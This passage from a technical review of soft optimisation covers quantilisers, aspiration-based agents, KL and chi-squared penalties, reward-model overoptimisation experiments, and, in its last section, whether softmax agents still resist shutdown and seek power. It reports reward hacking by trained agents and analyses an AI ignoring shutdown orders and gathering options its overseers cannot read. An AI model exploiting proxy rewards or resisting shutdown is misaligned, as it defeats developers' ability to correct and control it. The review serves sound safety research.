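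Some of the team's examples showed how correct beliefs about error can protect an agent from misleading scores. In one, the error in each score was normally distributed, but its standard deviation varied randomly from plan to plan, and the agent could not see which plans had the noisiest scores. An extreme score most likely came from a plan whose error had a large standard deviation. The expected true value was highest for moderate scores and fell back towards the average for very high ones, so an agent that knew how the errors arose would choose a plan with a moderate score, without any random choice or cap. When the team combined several sources of error, the expected value rose and fell more than once as the score increased, so a cut-off at the top would have missed some of the score ranges where expected value was low.

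Real agents have only approximate beliefs, and maximising expected value under those beliefs brings the problem back. The agent's estimate of a plan's expected value is itself a proxy, so a search will favour plans whose estimates are too high. The team simulated a mixture of safe plans, whose scores were informative, and unsafe plans, whose scores were not. An agent with approximate beliefs about which plans were safe could still do worse by choosing the most extreme scores. The team concluded that Bayesian reasoning can overcome Goodhart's law but that mistaken beliefs can reintroduce it. It had not yet tested whether soft optimisation does better in practice.

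Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, change the beliefs on purpose. Their agent receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward of $-L$, a large negative number, is also possible. After a long run of high rewards it has a lot to lose, and it avoids new schemes that might lead to $-L$. Suppose that it expects 0.9 from familiar behaviour and 1 from a new scheme, and gives the scheme a probability $\varepsilon$ of ending in $-L$. It will try the scheme only if

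$$\varepsilon < \frac{0.1}{1 + L}.$$

With $L = 999$, the chance of disaster must be below one in 10,000. If the agent's predicted value falls below a fixed threshold, a trusted mentor takes over.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove two results about this agent. First, its average shortfall against its best mentor shrinks towards zero over time, even though it asks for guidance less and less often. Second, the agent will not cause any kind of event that a sufficiently simple computer program can recognise before a mentor has caused one. This protection differs from a quantiliser's because it limits novelty instead of probability. It still depends on the mentors, because once a mentor has caused an accident of some kind, the second result no longer rules out the agent causing another. It also gives no protection against harms that take a long program to recognise.

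### Three experiments with quantilisers

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks. Each had a true reward and a flawed proxy, and the agents could learn from recordings of people playing.

In Mountain Car, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. Carey collected 901 demonstrations by playing by hand. In Hopper, which had 3,835 demonstrations, a one-legged robot should stay upright and move forward, but the proxy rewards it for leaning forward at the ankle. The third task was the Atari game Video Pinball, with 380 demonstrations from a public dataset. Players can collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The proxy is the game's score, and the true reward is the score minus a penalty for time spent using this trick.

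Carey's quantilisers learned by imitating only the demonstrations in the top fraction $q$ by proxy score. For each task, Carey compared them with an imitator that learned from all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy.

The reinforcement learners all found ways to exploit the proxy. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball. The quantilisers got more true reward than these agents on every task, but they clearly beat the imitator only in Hopper at $q = 0.01$. Larger values of $q$ made little difference in Hopper, and on the other two tasks the quantilisers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

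The paper is inconsistent about which values of $q$ it used. Its description of the method gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5, but its results cover 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, and the one clear success falls outside the stated range.

It also came from a task where Taylor's theorem gave no guarantee. Of the three tasks, only Video Pinball met the theorem's conditions, because its penalty could only lower the true reward. In Hopper, the people who leaned further forward also tended to play better, so selecting demonstrations by the proxy favoured good ones. The reinforcement learner went far beyond anything a person had done, and the proxy stopped tracking good play.

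Selecting demonstrations also leaves less training data. At $q = 0.01$, a quantiliser has about 38 demonstrations in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. Some of the poor results may come from this shortage, since a badly trained imitator can perform worse than the people it imitates. The experiments support quantilising over maximising a bad proxy, but they give little reason to prefer quantilising to imitation.

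### Aiming at a target

Heitzig and his colleagues at SatisfIA avoid maximisation by giving the agent a target, which they call an aspiration. Unlike a satisficer, which may overshoot its threshold, an aspiration-based agent must make the expected total equal the target or keep it within a set range.

*Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) uses the example of a household robot that buys apples. The household eats 21 a week and wants five in reserve, so if it has $x$ apples left, the target is to buy $26 - x$. Buying hundreds of apples would be as much a failure as buying none.

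An agent that only has to hit a target on average could toss a weighted coin and then either maximise or minimise. If its task were to return the global temperature to its pre-industrial level, it might choose at random between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The proposed algorithm looks for more moderate actions. For each action, it calculates the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could still reach afterwards. It then picks an action whose range contains the target, or randomises between one that falls short and one that overshoots. After each step, it updates the target based on the outcome.

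Suppose the robot wants 2.5 apples on average, and the market sells packs of three. Walking there always works and allows a total of three or six apples. The bus arrives in time only two times in three, so taking it gives an expected total of anywhere from two to four apples. That range contains 2.5, so the robot can take the bus. If the bus arrives in time, the robot aims for an average of 3.75 apples by buying one pack with a probability of 75% and two packs otherwise. Its overall average is then $\frac{2}{3} \times 3.75 = 2.5$. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer prove that the method always hits the target on average if the target is feasible and the agent's model of the world is correct.

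*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. For example, a shopper might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. The method's preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible combinations of state, action and next state. Quantilising whole policies is much harder to scale, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The guarantee covers only finite worlds in which the agent can never return to an earlier state.

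Usually, many policies will meet the target, so the designer can have the agent prefer cautious ones. The project's *Informal introduction* (2024) suggests preferring actions that change the environment less, are less novel, or leave the agent less able to transform the world. The protection has to come from how the agent chooses among these policies, because harmful ones can meet the target too. In the thousand-plan example, an agent with a target of 8 can take an ordinary plan that scores 8 and has a true value of 8, which beats the best quantiliser. But it can also meet the target by taking the corrupt plan 8% of the time and a worthless plan otherwise, for an expected true value of −80.

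A target can also require an agent to fail on purpose. Heitzig wants users to specify a probability of success well below 100%, so that the agent doesn't start maximising its chance of success, as the agent painting a pink car would. But if the target is exactly 95% and the agent could manage 99%, it has to fail deliberately some of the time. Specifying a range instead of an exact target reduces this waste.

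So far these agents have worked better as planners with a known model than as learners. Clément Dumas tried to train them during a two-month internship with Heitzig (*Aspiration-based Q-learning*, 2023). The results were promising in simple repeated choices between options with noisy rewards, but disappointing in more complex settings. Early in training, the agents underestimated how much reward they could get, so they began each episode by taking the best actions available and overshot the target. Later in training, they learned to avoid reward towards the end of the episode.

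Dumas explains that an ordinary maximiser's value estimates can be far from the true values as long as they rank the best action first, whereas an agent that aims at a target needs accurate estimates. When he trained the estimates for a million steps instead of 100,000, the method that rescales the target caught up with a simpler one that subtracts the reward already received. The simpler method can't guarantee that the agent will meet its target, because an agent with a target of 10 that receives 15 at the first step must then aim for −5, which may be impossible.

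## What happens when language models are optimised softly?

Developers of language models routinely optimise softly, and their experiments are the best evidence of how softening works in practice. The usual setting is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer. The reward model's score is the proxy objective. The base distribution is the language model before this stage, usually already trained to imitate answers that people wrote.

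Developers soften optimisation in three main ways. They can add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from the base distribution. They can stop training early. Or they can leave the model unchanged and use best-of-$n$ sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of $n$ answers.

The reward model has learned mostly from answers like those of the base model, so its scores are less reliable for other answers. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a model trained without a KL penalty can collapse onto a narrow range of high-scoring answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In theory, the penalised model follows the softmax rule, which *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets as updating a prior (the base model) on evidence (the reward). Training only approximates this rule. At each step, the model writes some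 answers and is adjusted slightly based on their scores minus the penalty.

### When does optimisation start to hurt?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, set the pattern for later experiments. Measuring the true value of answers throughout training would take far too many human judgements, so the researchers replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). They used it to judge 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict those judgements. They trained a language model using one of these smaller models as a proxy for the gold model, and tracked how its answers scored on the gold model as it trained.

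The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the researchers fitted one curve to best-of-$n$ and another to reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method, and $\beta$ is unrelated to the softmax temperature. A larger $\beta$ makes the gold score start falling sooner. For best-of-$n$, the score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. A developer who could see the gold score would have plenty of room to stop before losing all the gains, but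 nobody sees it in ordinary training.

The best-of-$n$ curve passed a demanding test. The KL divergence of best-of-$n$ from the base model is

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 6 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. The researchers chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

Larger reward models withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

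Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Many changes to a model add to the divergence without affecting its reward, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked much more similar, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

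Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning didn't improve this trade-off. At a given KL divergence, the penalised model scored higher on the proxy but not measurably higher on the gold reward. The penalty only made the model settle closer to the base model, much as stopping early would have. The researchers set the penalty to zero in all their other experiments, though they cautioned that the finding might depend on their training settings.

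They also considered collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model $k$ times during optimisation. If the curve keeps its shape after each round, retraining adds $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. This would delay the downturn but wouldn't recover what the model loses to ordinary noise in the scores. They didn't test this prediction.

The gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement. If it gave high scores to answers that merely looked good, those answers would have counted as successes in the experiment.

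### How much optimisation can the data support?

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons gave better gold scores, but found no simple formula for the improvement. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* and tested it with larger models. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 pairs of answers judged by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-$n$ reached at any $n$.

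This peak grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 57% for a straight line in $M$. Using $\ln M$ without the square root did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the experiment is clear evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the exact curve. The pattern held when the researchers used the softmax rule instead of best-of-$n$, and when random noise reversed about a third of the judgements.

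Their theory gives an upper limit on how far any method can improve on the base model. If the gold scores of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. Further optimisation can help while $K$ is the smaller one. Once $K$ exceeds the other quantity, only more data can raise the limit. Ten times as many comparisons support about 2.3 more nats. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by about 37% if $p = 1$, and by about 84% if $p = 0.01$.

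This gives a developer a way to choose how soft to be, but it doesn't explain why the gold score eventually falls. In the proof, the proxy is the correct expected value of each answer given the data, and an agent with such a proxy doesn't need to be soft. Real reward models are less well calibrated.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares best-of-$n$ with the highest average reward that any method could obtain at each KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ came close to this limit throughout the paper's experiments, so more elaborate methods could add little reward at the same KL divergence. But this reward is the reward model's score, and weaker KL penalties were associated with more exploitation of that model's errors.

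### Heavy tails and rare outcomes

A KL penalty can fail badly if the reward model makes enormous errors on rare answers, because large probability ratios on uncommon outcomes add so little to the divergence. Suppose the base model produces some outcome once in a million answers, and training raises this to 1% without changing the relative probabilities of the rest. The KL divergence is

$$0.01 \ln \frac{0.01}{0.000001} + 0.99 \ln \frac{0.99}{0.999999} \approx 0.08 \text{ nats}.$$

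A quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ could raise the probability of the same outcome to at most one in 100,000, even though its KL divergence from the base model is 2.3 nats, about 28 times as large.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a theorem based on this weakness. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any average score, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy within the budget reaches that score. If the true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the base model's as the budget shrinks to zero, so a policy can score very high on the proxy with almost no gain in true value.

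One can build such a policy by choosing a high threshold $t$ and raising the probability of scoring above it to $c/t$, which adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score. Suppose $c = 10$ and the base model has a heavy tail, exceeding a score of $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. At $t = 1{,}000$, the policy raises the probability of a one-in-a-million event to 1% and gains at least about 10 points, with a KL divergence from the base model of 0.08 nats. At $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, it raises the probability of a one-in-a-trillion event to one in 100,000 and gains as much with a divergence of only 0.00015 nats. With an exponential tail, where the base model exceeds $t$ with probability $e^{-t}$, the same 10 points would require about 10 nats at either threshold.

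The results are much better when the error has a light tail. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is also independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

The theorem shows that bad policies exist within the budget, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a constant penalty, the score and the KL divergence will probably both grow. They are more worried about training that holds the KL divergence at a fixed level, because the model could then keep raising its score by making rare exploits more extreme. It might also reduce divergence by letting its ordinary answers get worse.

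They also tested whether the scores from real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens with two reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and a stronger one, Starling, with 7 billion. They also used Starling to score 16,000 more realistic texts from a chat model. The scores were roughly normally distributed for the smaller model and for the realistic texts. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to interpret, but one standard estimate was consistent with a light tail.

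Random sampling reveals little about the far tail, so the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03, which makes it a very inefficient way for a model to exploit the theorem. However, they couldn't search all of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings, and a light-tailed score suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed.

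If reward models have light tails, the theorem cannot explain why the gold score fell in the OpenAI experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and true value depend on each other, so that the answers a reward model overrates most tend to be bad. A KL penalty does not guarantee protection in that case. They conclude that the penalty alone cannot explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback has worked as well as it has.

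Putting an upper limit on the reward is a simple safeguard, but it can distort the goal. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, so a trading agent whose reward was limited in both directions would have no more reason to avoid a loss far beyond the lower limit than a loss at that limit.

### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty keeps the agent close to a base model that imitates people the designer trusts. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to the base model and still do things those people never would.

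KL divergences don't behave like ordinary distances. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, the imitator takes it once in a thousand times, and the agent copies the imitator exactly. The person's KL divergence from the imitator is then only 0.001 nats, and the agent's is zero. But the agent's divergence from the person is infinite, because the agent sometimes takes an action that the person never takes.

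A careful imitator has good reason to assign some probability to such actions. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the recorded human behaviour, giving more weight to shorter programs. Each program has a slightly longer variant that behaves identically until some new kind of event occurs, then pursues the highest possible reward. Existing data can't rule out the variant, because the event hasn't happened yet. If the variant is 20 bits longer, the imitator gives it about a millionth of the original's weight. An agent could therefore wait for the event and then maximise reward indefinitely, with a total KL divergence from the imitator of only about 14 nats.

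More human data hardly helps, because simple new events keep happening, even though each one stops being new once it is recorded. Cohen and colleagues prove that as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an openly available language model, which served as both the base model and a simulated student. The agent played a teacher talking to the student and got a higher reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. They first tried the usual fixed KL penalty per token, but it was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-scoring strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. So they set a strict KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation instead.

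With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student said nothing in return, and the program that rated the student's tone gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5 out of 1. The agent used a large part of its 20 nats in the first few turns. After some silence, the base model predicted more silence, so staying silent used few additional nats. With 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently. Another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations and chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time.

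Ten nats correspond to a probability ratio of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores a student, so the agent was probably further from human behaviour than its KL budget suggested. With the same total budget, empty replies were about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones at 10 nats, and more frequent at 20, even though the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers track the total divergence rather than the average per token.

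The experiment shows that an imitator can allow simple behaviour that people would avoid, and that training can find it. It doesn't show an agent waiting for a new event or taking control, and Cohen and colleagues say that current systems are too weak to test that part of the theory. A quantiliser over whole conversations with $q = 0.1$ could make silence at most ten times as likely as it is under the imitator, but errors in the imitator also weaken the quantiliser's guarantee.

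The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of several plausible models of the person gives it. Suppose one model gives three actions probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 39% and 1%. The imitator gives them 60%, 30% and 0%, and asks a person for help in the remaining 10% of cases. If one of the models is the true model of the person, an agent within a given KL budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person.

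This imitator needs less help over time, but nobody knows how to build it at a practical scale. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a step towards it. They hesitate to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because every model in the group might miss the same possibility.

### Chi-squared penalties

Another response to the weakness of KL divergence is to replace it with a measure that penalises large probability ratios more heavily. The chi-squared divergence is the average probability ratio minus one:

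$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(a)}{p(a)}\right] - 1.$$

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so an outcome that becomes 10,000 times as likely counts as only about 9, compared with 10,000 in the chi-squared divergence. To show the difference, we calculate the value of each measure for the quantiliser with $q = 0.1$. The table shows the highest probability that another rule could assign to a one-in-a-million outcome without exceeding the quantiliser's value.

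| Limit | Highest probability |
|---|---:|
| Probability ratio of at most 10 | 0.001% |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 9 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence of at most 2.3 nats | 20% |

The chi-squared limit is a large improvement on the KL limit, but it still allows the outcome 300 times as often as a direct cap does.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found a guarantee that uses this divergence. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, which must be positive. Write $\Delta s$ and $\Delta v$ for the new policy's gains in average proxy and true reward, and $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_v$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

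$$\frac{\Delta v}{\sigma_v} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta s}{\sigma_s} - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Suppose that $r = 0.8$ and the scores are normally distributed. Choosing at random from the top half raises the average score by 0.80 standard deviations, and the square-root term subtracts 0.6, so the policy is guaranteed to improve true reward by at least 0.25 standard deviations. Choosing from the top tenth raises the score by 1.75, but the term subtracts 1.8, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The guarantee is cautious, because if true reward and the score were jointly normal, choosing from the top tenth would improve true reward by about 1.4 standard deviations.

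The guarantee depends on an accurate estimate of $r$. The theorem doesn't apply to the thousand-plan example, where the correlation is negative. But a designer whose sample missed the corrupt plan would not know that the theorem doesn't apply, and the formula would then set the penalty to zero.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare how often each policy reaches each combination of state and action, much as Kosoy's quantilal policy does with states. Penalties on language models usually compare the probabilities of individual actions. In one of their simulations, an agent gives insulin to diabetic patients, and its proxy puts too much weight on saving money. Giving slightly less insulin each time looks like a small change, but it eventually takes patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

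The table shows the median true reward over five runs for this task, for a simulated pandemic in which the agent sets the lockdown level, and for a language model whose true reward is the score from a large reward model. Higher is better.

| Training | Glucose (thousands) | Pandemic | Language model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base policy | −72.6 | −12.26 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −599.0 | −29.57 | 9.16 |
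| KL, actions only | −73.4 | −12.20 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions only | −74.8 | −12.29 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −48.9 | −11.73 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −47.6 | −11.17 | – |

Training without a penalty was far worse than not training at all. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, comparing states as well as actions mattered much more than the choice between KL and chi-squared. The last two rows are empty for the language model because it gives a single answer to each prompt, which makes comparing states and actions equivalent to comparing actions alone.

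For the language model, the chi-squared penalty beat the KL penalty by 0.13. This is weak evidence that it performs better at its best strength, because the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs. The chi-squared penalty also gave more consistent results and worked across a wider range of strengths. This is useful because the table reports each penalty at its best strength, and a developer without access to the true reward would have no direct way to identify that strength.

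### Pessimistic best-of-n

Best-of-$n$ has a single setting, and $n$ has to do two jobs. More draws give the agent a better chance of finding a good answer, but also more chances to find one that the reward model overrates. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measured this conflict. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers (the root of its mean squared error). Let $C$ be the average probability ratio of some better policy that the agent is trying to match. Leaving out constant factors, best-of-$n$ falls short of that policy by at most

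$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The first term is the risk of not drawing a good enough answer. The second is the damage from errors, which grows with $n$ because best-of-$n$ can make a badly overrated answer up to $n$ times as likely.

With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the best choice is about 440 draws, and the shortfall is at most about 0.31. No method can guarantee a shortfall much smaller than $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which is 0.03 here. Huang and colleagues prove that, in general, no choice of $n$ lets best-of-$n$ reach this limit, although it can when the better policy has no very large probability ratios.

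Their alternative, which they call inference-time pessimism, does reach it. It uses a chi-squared penalty, for which the best rule is

$$\pi(a) = p(a)\,\max\!\left\{0,\ \frac{s(a) - \lambda}{\beta}\right\}.$$

The constant $\lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to one. A plan's probability rises linearly with its score, rather than exponentially as under softmax. In the thousand-plan example at $\beta = 10$, softmax picks the corrupt plan 93% of the time, while this rule picks it about 1% of the time. But the size of the score still matters. If the corrupt plan scored 1,000 instead of 100, this rule would pick it about 10% of the time, while a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ would still pick it 1% of the time.

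To apply the rule, the agent draws a batch of answers and uses their scores to estimate $\lambda$. It then keeps drawing answers, accepting each with a probability that depends on its score, until it accepts one. The developer sets softness through $\beta$ and computing effort through the number of draws. Once there are enough draws, more can't push the result below the guaranteed level.

Huang and colleagues tested both methods on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. As the number of draws grew, the accuracy of best-of-$n$ rose and then fell, while its proxy score kept rising. The pessimistic method's proxy score levelled off, and its accuracy held steady. The developer still has to choose $\beta$, and the ideal value depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which may both be unknown.

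### Hedged sampling and better rewards

A simpler option is to keep best-of-$n$ and choose $n$ more carefully. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows under what conditions optimising a flawed reward too hard must eventually make answers worse, and offers a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best setting before that point. In the paper's experiments, hedging did significantly better than ordinary best-of-$n$ for little extra computation. HedgeTune can't find the turning point from the flawed reward alone, so its results depend on how good the available evidence about true reward is.

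The paper also introduces Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of draws follows a Poisson distribution. When rewards are spread evenly, as they are if a developer replaces each score with its rank, this method comes extremely close to the softmax rule. It also keeps the probability ratio capped at the average number of draws. So a developer can get nearly the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence without retraining the model.

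Other recent proposals aim to make optimisation less dependent on the reward model's weak points. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) changes the training process, but warns that its theory covers only certain kinds of exploitation and that users should watch for others. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) deals with cheap substitutes for human judgement, such as ratings from another language model. It derives a rule for choosing which answers to use when correcting the substitute, based on the worst case within a stated class of reward functions. A more accurate reward allows harder optimisation, but both approaches still require someone to judge which errors are possible.

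### Do developers still use the KL penalty?

*How to post-train on a surrogate*, from October 2026, describes the KL-penalised objective as standard in modern training. But DAPO, a 2025 method for training models to reason at length before answering, leaves the penalty out. Its developers argued that a model has to change a lot to learn to produce long chains of reasoning, so keeping it close to the original model serves no purpose.

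The original reason for the penalty was that a learned reward model becomes unreliable on unfamiliar answers. That reason is much weaker for a reasoning model trained on maths problems, because a program can check the final answers and no learned reward model is needed. But automatic checks can have gaps too. A coding model might pass its tests by writing a program that handles only the tested cases. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* addresses the exploitation of both learned and automatically checked rewards.

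The OpenAI experiments make dropping the penalty seem less risky, because the penalty did no more in them than early stopping would have. A developer who drops it still needs a way to tell when to stop training, such as regular tests that aren't part of the training reward.

Some softness can remain even without the KL penalty. The training algorithm in the OpenAI experiments limits how far each update moves the model from its most recent version. Gao and colleagues found that this seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, though they didn't know why. The limit slows the model's movement away from the base model but doesn't cap the total distance, so a long enough training run can still take it far away.

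## Does a soft optimiser still seek power and resist shutdown?

People expect powerful optimisers to exploit errors in a score, but they also expect almost any long-term goal to give an agent a reason to gather resources and stay switched on, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. In 2022 Dai asked Cannell which of the standard arguments for AI risk would fail if capable agents used softmax instead of argmax. Dai expected the argument about resources and shutdown to still hold.

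### Shutdown as a choice between two scores

Dai imagined an AI that has a flawed utility function and quickly makes itself superintelligent. Its operators then order it to shut down, but it estimates that staying on is worth vastly more than stopping. Softmax therefore gives staying on a probability close to 1, so the agent almost certainly ignores the order, as an argmax agent would.

Suppose that complying and resisting are equally likely under the base distribution, and that resisting scores $D$ points more. A softmax agent complies with probability

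$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{D/\beta}}.$$

With a gap of 20 and a temperature of $\beta = 1$, the probability that the agent complies is about two in a billion. Raising $\beta$ to 10 increases this to about 12%, and raising it to 100 increases it to 45%. But at $\beta = 100$ the agent barely distinguishes between good and bad plans whose scores differ by a few points, so it isn't much use.

The designer also can't be sure how large the gap will be, so a temperature that is high enough for a short task can be far too low for a long one. An agent that earns one point a day loses 20 points if shutdown prevents 20 days of work, and 3,650 if it prevents ten years of work. At $\beta = 100$, the agent with ten years to lose would comply with fewer than one in a quadrillion shutdown orders.

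### Is convergence on empowerment good news?

Cannell thought that Dai's example assumed the failure it was meant to explain. If the designer has already given a superintelligence a badly wrong goal, the rule it uses to choose hardly matters. He was disputing a different claim, that argmax turns any slight error in the utility function into a disaster as the agent plans further ahead.

He instead expected long-range uncertainty to cancel out the effect of small errors, and he considered this good news. Agents that can't tell which distant futures they will favour all default to empowerment, which means keeping their options open.

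A simple model supports the first part of his argument. Suppose an agent will later choose among $m$ futures, but doesn't yet know how good each will be. Let their values be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The best future is worth 0 on average if $m = 1$, about 1.5 if $m = 10$ and about 3.2 if $m = 1{,}000$. The agent therefore gains from having more futures to choose from, whatever the details of its goal.

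However, shutdown leaves the agent with only one future, so an agent that otherwise has 1,000 possible futures expects to lose about 3.2 by accepting it. A softmax agent with $\beta = 1$ would resist about 96% of the time. Uncertainty about distant outcomes removes the effect of small errors in the goal, but it doesn't remove the agent's reason to resist shutdown.

The convergence also seems unlikely to benefit people. An agent with a good goal and one with a bad goal behave alike while they gather options, so overseers can't tell them apart by watching. The difference appears when the uncertainty clears and each agent starts to use what it has gathered. By then, people may no longer be able to stop either one. The agent can also gain some options, such as control of the off switch, only if people lose them. Convergence on empowerment would be much better for people if the agent were trying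 to keep people's options open rather than its own.

Keeping options open may not lead to a takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. Gallow also distinguishes a bias towards preserving options from a bias towards maximising the chance that they remain. Both points make a takeover seem less certain, but they are less reassuring about shutdown, which closes nearly all of an agent's options at once.

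Dai replied that if an AI needs softmax to compete, developers will build softmax agents, and he couldn't see why the rest of the case against argmax wouldn't apply to them.

### Retargetable rules

Turner and colleagues showed in 2021 that, in certain simple environments, most reward functions make it optimal to stay alive and keep options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) bears directly on Dai's question because it extends this result to agents that don't optimise. It finds that the tendency depends on whether a decision rule is retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one kind of outcome to another.

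Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. The character can die to a nearby ghost, or avoid it and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the agent's utility function assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. The ghost has the highest value in two of the six possible orders. In those two, swapping the ghost's value with either fruit's makes the agent go for that fruit instead. So for every order that leads to death, two others lead to survival.

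To state this generally, let $f(X \mid u)$ be the probability that a rule picks an outcome in the set $X$ when its utility function is $u$. The rule is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a rearrangement $\phi$ of the utilities such that, for every $u$,

$$f(A \mid u) > f(B \mid u) \;\implies\; f(B \mid \phi u) > f(A \mid \phi u).$$

Suppose $n$ rearrangements all do this, and no two of them ever produce the same utility function from functions that favour $A$. Then each function that favours $A$ has $n$ counterparts that favour $B$, and no two functions share a counterpart. So among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least $n$ times as many favour $B$ as favour $A$. In the Pac-Man example, $n = 2$.

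This proof doesn't require the agent to maximise. The table shows the chance that Pac-Man survives under several rules. Each of the three columns for the ghost's value covers two of the six orders. Turner and Tadepalli worked out all the rows except softmax at $\beta = 10$, which follows from the same formula.

| Rule | Ghost worth 0 | Ghost worth 5 | Ghost worth 10 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
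| Argmax | 100% | 100% | 0% | 67% |
| Choose the lowest utility | 0% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
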